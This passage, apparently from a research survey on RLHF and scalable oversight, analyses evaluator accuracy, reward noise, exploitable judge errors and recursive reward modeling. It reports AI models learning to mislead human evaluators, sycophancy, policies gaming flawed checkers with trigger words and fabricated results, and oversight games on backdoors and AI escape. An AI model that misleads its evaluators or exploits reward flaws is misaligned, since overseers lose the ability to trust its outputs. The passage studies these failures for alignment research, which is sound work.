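| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses these results, sets the 9.4-point rise in approval beside a 1.8-point fall in correctness.

The evaluators spent as much time after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540. But models trained with RLHF invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator thought to write. One evaluator missed the errors in such a program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but caught those in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%.

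When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, correctness rose and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Even before any RLHF, the evaluators judged poorly. They were wrong on 41–43% of the passages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so three minutes gave the evaluators little basis for a judgment. The study shows that people's accuracy can fall once a model has trained on a reward that shares their weaknesses. It did not ask anyone to write an answer, so it cannot show whether people judge better or worse than they write.

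In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to sound right, because it lacks the information it needs to answer correctly and the reward cannot indicate whether its answer is correct. According to the critics, the study's first author replied that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, and the original team regarded limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

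The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so we do not know how often people would have accepted the newer model's remaining errors.

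This makes the question-answering result a less reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The programming result is more reliable, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. But the training also limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have pushed the model toward the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, though the signal there came from users rather than paid annotators. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the model endorsing one user's claim to be God.

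Experiments provide some evidence as well. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On marketplace tasks, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how preference data can tilt a reward toward agreeing with the user, and how that tilt affects a model's behavior. The exact size of the effect in the original study is now doubtful, but the effect itself has support that does not depend on that code.

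### Is checking generally easier than doing?

There are so few direct measurements that much of the confidence that people judge better than they demonstrate comes from a general belief that checking is easier than doing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives two good examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly find out whether the site works.

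*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the pattern to the difficulty of search. Someone producing an answer has to find it among a vast number of possibilities, while someone checking it has only one candidate to look at. According to the paper, the difference should be larger in creative work, which has to be new as well as good. It adds that checks in such fields are only approximate, so using them to select answers improves the average answer but doesn't guarantee that any answer is correct.

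Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. On this view, researchers who build on each other's results already rely on evaluation being easier than doing the work.

The opposing case begins by questioning the analogy to P ≠ NP. The conjecture only concerns problems in the class NP, where proposed solutions are quick to check by definition, so it doesn't show how many of the problems we care about are quick to check. Everyday examples may be selected in the same way, because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can inspect.

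Tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to judge are also easy to find. Someone asked for a product of exactly two primes can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633 in a minute. Someone who sees only 8,633 and wants to confirm that it qualifies must try 23 smaller primes as divisors before reaching 89. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy but the check becomes infeasible.

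Defenders reasonably reply that the person who made the number knows its factors and can hand them over, which makes the check easy again. More generally, a customer can refuse any work that comes without a convincing demonstration that it is right. If a contractor delivers a program that nobody can follow, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

The reply works when a short demonstration exists and the customer would notice a false one. Either condition may not hold for the properties that matter most in oversight, which tend to involve the absence of something. A visitor to Wei's website can see in a minute that photographs load and messages arrive, but not that the code has no security holes. A person can confirm that a hole exists by looking at one place, which a colleague or an AI critic can point out, but confirming that there are none requires examining every place.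 Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others. In a program with 20 flaws, the reviewer is virtually certain to find at least one and reject the program, but has only a 12% chance of finding them all.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. A fair chance of catching bad work may be enough when a client is deciding whether to trust a contractor again, since a contractor who expects to be caught has a reason to do the job properly. But if the decision is whether to run code that might be malicious, a single missed flaw can cause the harm the check was meant to prevent. Leike concedes much of this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He calls it an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, and writes that if reviewers cannot safely run a program, rewriting it from scratch could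 be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also gives the example of nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot test them without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market.

A person may be much better at judging the visible qualities of a piece of work than at producing them, but no better at judging the hidden ones than at producing them. A single preference between two answers combines both kinds of judgment. In a small example from the math study, participants spotted flawed solutions reasonably well overall, but their accuracy was close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

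## How accurate the judge has to be

People overlook hidden flaws, so they approve some bad answers on almost any task. That may not matter much if optimization accounts for most of the gain from preference tuning, since a policy might then learn well from a poor judge. Most experiments on this idea use automatic judges, such as a language model or a set of tests for a program, because researchers can control or measure the judges' mistakes. Training can tolerate a surprising number of random mistakes, but even a few can ruin it if the policy learns to cause them.

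### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a judge gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. Its false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of incorrect answers it approves, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. A single number measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect judge has $J = 1$. A judge that approves correct and incorrect answers equally often has $J = 0$, and one that approves incorrect answers more often has a negative $J$.

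Let $r^*$ be the reward a perfect judge would give and $\tilde r$ the reward the actual judge gives. Errors are random if their chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about it. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $\rho^+$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = J\,\big(r^* - \mathbb{E}[r^*]\big)$$

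With a positive $J$, random errors leave the average direction of training unchanged and scale the signal by $J$.

Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so that $J = 0.7$, and the model is right 30% of the time. Correct answers earn an average reward of 0.9, incorrect ones earn 0.2, and the overall average is 0.41. On average, a correct answer beats the overall average by 0.49, and an incorrect one falls short by 0.21. With a perfect judge these gaps would be 0.7 and 0.3, so the judge's errors shrink both to 70% of their size. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which in this example reduces the signal slightly further, to about 65% of what a perfect judge would give.

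In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of error rates and several others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

| False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | $J$ | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
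| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The judge with $J = 0.7$ produced a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the perfect judge. With $J$ just below zero, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve these problems. Of the two judges with $J = 0.3$, the one that approved wrong answers did more harm than the one that rejected right ones.

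In Rad and colleagues' theory, if a judge's errors are random and its $J$ is positive, the errors only slow learning, and training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge. Halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their runs were too short to confirm that the final accuracy would be the same.

The prediction also assumes no penalty for leaving the reference policy, but RLHF normally includes one. With the penalty, multiplying the reward difference by $J$ has the same effect on the best policy as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. If the model starts at 30% correct and $\beta = 0.5$, a perfect judge leads to 76% correct answers and the judge with $J = 0.7$ to 63%. Longer training would not close that gap. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work is covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors in training with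 such a penalty. Their setup also lacked clipping, which may explain part of the loss.

The best-known example of tolerance comes from Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. This left a $J$ of only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues inverted half of the rewards, which made $J$ zero, the model did not learn.

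Other models are less tolerant of wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen may be an unusually easy test case, since some Qwen models have improved even when rewards were assigned by coin toss.

Human comparisons look good enough by this measure. Someone who picks the better of two answers 75% of the time approves the better one in 75% of cases and the worse one in 25%, so $J = 0.5$. The accuracy of 82–89% estimated earlier from raters' agreement gives a $J$ of 0.64 to 0.78. But both that estimate and the theory assume that errors are random.

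### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of judges' errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. An error is exploitable if it depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. When a judge makes such errors, $J$ depends on the current policy as well as the judge. Suppose a judge's only error is to approve incorrect answers that have a certain feature. If 1% of the incorrect answers have it, $J$ is 0.99. Once the policy gives every incorrect answer that feature, the same judge has a false-positive rate of 100% and a $J$ of zero.

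Egashira, Vero and colleagues observed this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check perfectly, and then built specific mistakes into the checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to around 90%.

Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. False negatives that depended on the form of the answer had the same effects. In an extreme case, the checker rejected any answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

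False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, it was approving almost every incorrect answer by about step 50. The reward then did little to push the model toward correct answers, and accuracy stopped rising well below what it reached with the perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues also made the checker approve any answer that contained a particular word. For one such word, the model inserted it and mostly continued to calculate correctly. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. Another word was associated with answers in which the model made up its result. Rewarding that word also reinforced making up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

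To explain the difference, the researchers calculated how good the answers with a given feature $t$ are, compared with the model's other answers to the same question:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that have the feature, and $A^*(y)$ is how far an answer's true reward is above or below its group's average, divided by the spread. Common features tended to cause collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare features with a negative $C(t)$ usually disappeared during training, because correct answers without them were also earning rewards.

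The judge's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. The new checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because they learned to miss consistently in one direction.

Similar failures occur with judges that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi cite Li, Wu and Liu, who trained a model on mathematics with a language model as the judge. In five of ten runs, the policy collapsed, mostly onto worthless outputs that the judge approved, and it settled on them within about 170 steps. In work by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase.

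Not every systematic mistake leads to this. C. Zhang trained models with incomplete test suites that passed some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The number of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi classify these errors as ones a policy cannot trigger. They also note that a policy may be too weak to produce the feature that fools a judge, so a judge that works for a small model might fail with a more capable one.

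The survey covers narrow conditions. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The studies also differ in models, training budgets and reference standards, so Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects, not their size.

### Cheap judges in medicine, finance and law

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical, financial and legal questions that have no answer key. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged whether the answer met each criterion. The researchers screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to use in that role during training. They used three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as reference judges to assess the cheaper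 judges and score the trained models.

The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of easier and harder medical questions. The approximate values of $J$ are calculated from the study's agreement statistics, assuming the reference judges' verdicts are correct.

| Judge used in training | Approximate $J$ | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 0.42 |
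| GPT oss 20B | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Agreement with the reference judges poorly predicted which judge would train the best model. Grok 4.20 agreed with them less than GPT oss 20B did, but the model it trained scored nine points higher on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that GRPO cancels out mistakes that affect all answers to a question equally. Chance may also explain some of the differences, because Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats of the training.

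Across all three fields, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each test. Models trained with a cheaper judge, chosen mainly by price, scored 2.7 points below the best on average and 6.2 points below on the mixed medical questions. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 to grade 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. The averages overstate how well Gemma 4 26B works as a judge, because the researchers selected it after seeing how well the models trained with it scored.

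Training with the weakest judges sometimes made models worse. With LFM2 24B, which was barely better than chance as a judge, the largest model ended about where it had started, but the smallest model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03 and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. More worryingly, Qwen3 8B had about the same $J$ as Gemma 4 26B but left models of all three sizes far worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues do not know why, and a developer who looked only at agreement would have had no reason to expect the decline.

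The study's only ground truth is the verdicts of the three frontier models. In a sample of medical criteria, all three agreed on 81.5%, so at least one was wrong on each of the rest. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a judge that is wrong 3% of the time would make no mistakes in 50 verdicts about one time in five.

Plesner and colleagues also did not specifically test whether the trained models exploited their judges. In finance and law, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. The longer answers may have been more thorough, or the judges may have rewarded padding. If the frontier models also prefer longer answers, their judgments would not reveal the problem.

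Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest this concern is realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical rubrics and examined the criteria that a judge newly credited during training. With a weak judge, the share of these credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. Yixin Liu and colleagues found that models trained against reasoning judges could also fool the stronger judge meant to provide the reference verdicts.

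A cheap judge can do nearly as well as an expensive one, as rated by a frontier model. We still don't know how much the answers improved by the standards of a careful doctor or lawyer.

### When it is easier to fool the judge than to be right

A toy case shows why the difficulty of the task matters. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and also to one kind of wrong answer that fools it. All other answers get 0. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, a result for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Since correct and fooling answers earn the same reward, their ratio does not change:

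$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{fooling})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{fooling})\,e^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})\,e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{fooling})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}$$

If the penalty is weak, training removes almost all the unrewarded answers. The final share of answers that fool the judge is then close to $f/(c+f)$, where $c$ and $f$ are the starting shares of correct answers and answers that fool the judge.

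| Correct at the start | Fooling at the start | $J$ at the start | Fooling after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 0.983 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.989 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.990 | 91% |

The judge has the same flaw in every row, and by the usual measure it is slightly more accurate on the hardest task than on the easiest. The measured reward also approaches 100% in every row, so the training curves would not reveal the problem.

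Training helps on the hardest task, raising the share of correct answers from 0.1% to about 9%. The judge's approval was just as misleading before training, when 91% of the answers it approved were wrong. But training raises the share of answers the judge approves from almost none to almost all.

Random errors at the same rate would be far less harmful. If the judge approved a random 1% of incorrect answers, each kind of incorrect answer would receive an average reward of only 0.01, compared with 1 for a correct answer. With a weak penalty and enough samples, training would then make almost every answer correct, even if only 0.1% were correct at the start.

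The fixed ratio assumes that training fully optimizes an objective with a penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the average reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and the penalty only counteracts that push. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' idealized model of GRPO without a penalty, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually takes over. In the toy case, fooling answers would then almost vanish from the easiest task and crowd out correct answers on the hardest.

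*SAGE* (2026) describes a related limit on exploration, in which rare lines of reasoning tend to stay rare under this kind of training even when they earn a reward. This is a problem for difficult tasks if the correct approach is rare.

The assumption that fooling answers make up 1% at every level of difficulty may also be wrong. On harder tasks, the judge may be easier to fool, or convincing wrong answers may be harder for the model to write. Training on easier problems first could also make correct answers more common by the time the model reaches the hard ones, which would improve the ratio of correct answers to fooling ones.

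### What this means for tasks beyond human ability

The evidence that training tolerates noise comes mostly from experiments that randomly flip some accurate verdicts. Human mistakes, however, often depend on how an answer is written. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, for example, people approved more of the wrong programs after RLHF. Adding judges averages out random mistakes but not the mistakes they share. A judge's accuracy can also decline as the model improves.

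A flawed judge is also harder to repair when nobody knows the right answers. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with the perfect one on some training steps. When they did this on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were mostly just delayed, but preventing collapse required doing it on every second step. In most cases the model also kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker, and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. On a task that people cannot evaluate, there is no perfect checker to use, and nobody can directly measure the false-positive rate.

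If weak judges are unavoidable, it is better for them to be too strict than too easy to fool. Suppose a judge on the hardest task in the table rejects 90% of correct answers at random but never approves a wrong one. Its $J$ is 0.1, while the judge that approves the fooling answers has a $J$ of 0.99. The strict judge would approve one answer in 10,000 at first, so learning would be extremely slow, but every reward would go to a correct answer. However, building a judge that is never fooled may be as difficult as building an accurate one.

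Even if optimization explains most of the gain from preference tuning, weak judges may still be unsafe for scalable oversight. A developer who trains a medical chatbot with a weak judge can ask doctors to check a sample of the chatbot's answers. But success there is poor evidence that a similar judge would work on alignment research that nobody can check, where correct answers may be rare and persuasive wrong ones common.

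## Recursive reward modeling and its imitation-based counterpart

Recursive reward modeling is meant to produce good judges for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Each trained model helps a person judge the next one, so the method depends on evaluation being easier than production at every step. Iterated amplification, a closely related proposal, uses the same kind of help to produce better demonstrations.

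### One level at a time

In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews the paper for the person in charge. This setup could be extended to more levels.

At the first level, a researcher trains an agent $A_1$ to answer narrow questions about papers, such as whether a table matches the data file behind it. The researcher can judge these answers without help, so this is ordinary RLHF. At the second level, $A_2$ writes complete reviews. A review may contain dozens of claims about the experiments, so the researcher has $A_1$ check them one by one before deciding which of two reviews is better. At the third level, $A_3$ does the research, and the researcher judges its papers with the help of $A_2$'s reviews.

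In general, developers train $A_k$ by RLHF on the judgments of a person assisted by $A_{k-1}$. The helper does a different job from the agent it helps to judge, and that job has to be simpler and narrower. For example, $A_2$ reviews papers but doesn't write them. The person does less of the work at each level, much as a chief executive sets a company's direction and leaves the details to others.

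The plan assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions from data accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues find the first assumption plausible because most people can learn other people's intentions, and because machine learning works well for other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat.

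Recursion turns this second assumption into a series of claims. Let $E_k$ be the claim that a person helped by $A_{k-1}$ can judge the work of $A_k$ well enough to train it. In $E_1$, the person has no help. Even if $E_1$ is true and $A_1$ is an excellent checker, $E_2$ could be false, because $A_1$'s checks might miss something that matters in a review. Training could then push $A_2$ in any direction on that point. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose what to check and another look for omissions, but then someone has to judge whether the second agent found every omission.

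They compare the whole argument to a proof by induction, which would work if errors stayed bounded from level to level. Experience with RLHF can support the base case, $E_1$, but the inductive step must also hold at levels that nobody has built.

Their analogy with complexity theory shows what the helpers contribute. Ordinary reward modeling resembles solving $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, where the agent proposes $x$ and the person checks whether $\varphi$ holds. A helper extends this to

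$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

For example, $x$ could be a program and $y$ an input chosen to break it. The person only has to check whether the program handles that one input. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", and a finite number of alternations covers essentially every formal statement that mathematicians care about. But the "for all" depends on how well $A_1$ searches. If $A_1$ misses a breaking input, the person will approve a faulty program.

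### Five levels at 95%

Suppose that each of five levels works 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the result. The chance that the whole chain works is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With twenty levels it is 36%.

The picture is much better if later levels correct earlier mistakes. Let $e_k$ be the chance that the result is wrong after level $k$, and suppose each level repairs a share $c$ of the errors it inherits:

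$$e_k = 0.05\,(1-e_{k-1}) + (1-c)\,e_{k-1}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the chain is 91% reliable after five levels and stays near that figure as more levels are added. Leike and colleagues also suggest using several agents at each level. A majority vote among three helpers with independent errors would raise the reliability of each level from 95% to 99.3%, and that of a five-level chain to 96%.

Levels may also share errors. If every level fails on the same 5% of cases, the whole chain works 95% of the time, which is better than 77%. But then a vote among three helpers gains nothing, and no later level corrects the mistakes. Some sharing seems likely because Leike and colleagues expect that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one agent. The same people may also judge at every level. If $A_1$ has learned to give help that only looks useful, the person who missed this at the first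 level will rely on that help at the second.

Nor is there any reason to expect the same reliability at every level, because it depends on how much stronger each model is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They measure skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose the overseer has an advantage of $a$ points over an opponent of equal general ability, and both sides improve at the same rate as their ability grows. For a total ability gap of $g$ points divided into $n$ equal steps, their formula reduces to

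$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(g/n\,-\,a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With $a = 400$ and $g = 800$, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 33% in four and 23% in ten, because more levels make each step easier but add more chances to fail. With $a = 0$, a single step is best but succeeds only 1% of the time. In this model, recursion helps only if the overseer already has an advantage over its equals, so the second assumption is as important here as in the original proposal.

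Engels and colleagues also had language models play four oversight games, and used the results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, though, and multiplied their success rates to get these estimates. In a real chain, the steps might depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink. The overseen models were also told to thwart the overseer, so these figures are more relevant to catching a saboteur than to training a cooperative assistant.

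### Judging a critique of a critique

Direct tests of recursive evaluation seem to be few. One of them is by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, to work on multiple-choice exam questions. At the first stage, participants answered a question. At the next, others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Higher stages did the same with pairs of critiques, and could also see the earlier work. Two of the tasks went up to critiques of critiques of critiques:

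| Stage | English reading, % correct | Mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 49.1 | 66.3 |
| Critique | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9 | 90.6 |
| Third-level critique | 67.2 | 93.8 |
| Majority vote among seven first answers | 57.0 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and no stage took much longer than answering. But much of the gain came from pooling several people's work. A third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven separate answers. A simple vote among seven answers achieved about 20 of the 27 points gained in mathematics and 8 of the 18 in English. Recursion added 8 to 10 points beyond that, which is encouraging but amounts to only five or six questions out of 64.

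The results were less regular when AI wrote the lower levels. The researchers chose harder questions, on which two Qwen2.5 models did better than the participants, and had the models answer the questions and critique their own work. People then gave a final answer after reading the models' output:

| Task and model | Model's first answers | People alone | People reading answers | People reading critiques | People reading second-level critiques |
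|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who read two of the model's answers did better than people working alone, and slightly to moderately better than the model's own first answers. This supports the idea that a person can add something to the work of a more capable system. It gives less support to recursion, since accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four settings. Each fall was only one to three questions and may be due to chance, but accuracy did not rise steadily as it did in the human experiment. The researchers also left out questions that the model always got wrong, where an overseer would most need to disagree with it.

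Models did poorly when they worked through all the levels without people. Qwen2.5 14B gave the most informative result. Its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when only one of the two answers it read was right, but just 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. At the next two levels, the rate when both inputs were wrong was no higher than 1.6%. In the terms used above, $c$ was close to zero for errors that both inputs shared.

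These were small models without special training as critics, and current models may correct far more. Wen, Lou and colleagues did not train any model on the final verdicts, so we don't know how well their judges would resist a policy that learns to exploit them. As of September 2026, there was too little evidence to compare the main proposals, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous AI systems fail, calls it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against debate or against reward models that grade each step of a solution.

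### What the record of RLHF supports

If preference tuning beats imitation mainly because people judge well, its record supports $E_1$. That record comes mostly from people comparing answers to ordinary requests without help. It makes $E_2$ more likely only to the extent that judging with an AI's help is like judging without it. The resemblance weakens with each level of recursion, as the person sees less of the work directly.

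If optimization explains most of the gain, the record supports the claim that training can turn a rough ranking into a better model, which every level of the recursion needs. A developer could train a good $A_1$ from fairly crude comparisons and then test it on papers with known errors. But the method's success is no evidence that the assisted judgments at level five are right. It may even be a reason for caution, because a better optimizer will find a judge's exploitable errors sooner.

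The explanation based on data favors recursion in one respect, because a person with a helper can probably judge more work per hour. $E_k$ was supposed to settle whether the additional labels are accurate. The gain may instead have come from a stronger source of answers, as in the AI-feedback experiments of Sharma and colleagues. The top level has no such source, because $A_k$ is meant to be the most capable model available. Delta learning could still provide a direction for improvement without one, but someone would have to know which of two answers is better.

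### Helping people to demonstrate

If people are only slightly better at judging answers than at producing them, developers could use AI assistance to produce better demonstrations instead. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for this called iterated amplification. A person $H$ answers a question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of a model $X$ and combining the replies. The model then learns to predict the answers of this combined system, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, directly, without splitting the question. The improved $X$ helps $H$ give better demonstrations, and the cycle repeats.

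Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. The two plans therefore differ mainly in whether the assisted person judges or demonstrates, so the source of RLHF's gains is relevant to choosing between them.

In amplification, nobody has to demonstrate the whole task. In one of the experiments, a rule sent each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the task was to find where a given number ends up after as many as 64 applications. $H$ only shows how to split a question and combine two answers, for example by asking $X$ where the number is after 32 applications, and then where *that* number is after 32 more. At first $X$ can't answer such questions, but $H$ can look up a single application without help. Once $X$ has learned single applications, $H$ can use it to demonstrate two, then four, and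 so on.

Amplification learned five toy tasks of this kind nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-coded program acted as $H$, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments cannot show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

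Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that amplification can match other ways of building AI on hard tasks if people can always divide what they cannot do into easier parts. It will fall short on any tasks that need flashes of insight that a large group of people dividing up the work cannot reproduce. Amplification therefore relies on people's ability to decompose tasks instead of their ability to judge.

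Splitting a question into simpler ones doesn't remove the need for judgment entirely, because $H$ has to decide what to do with each reply, including wrong ones. Errors can also build up quickly. A question that splits in two at each of five levels depends on 32 simple answers. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 32 are right only 72% of the time.

### Imitation without giving up on-policy training

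Plain imitation also has a cost if RLHF owes much of its success to optimization, because the model no longer learns from its own samples. On-policy distillation avoids this. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

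This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same direction that on-policy reinforcement learning minimizes. The earlier model, here the student, gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a teacher gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's acts as a reward of −1.8, −0.4 and +1.9. Training therefore lowers the probability of the worst answer and raises that of the best without anyone comparing them.

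Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting suggest that this kind of training also preserves more of a model's abilities than imitating a fixed set of answers. But it may make the model's outputs less varied, as the title of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* states for one version of the method.

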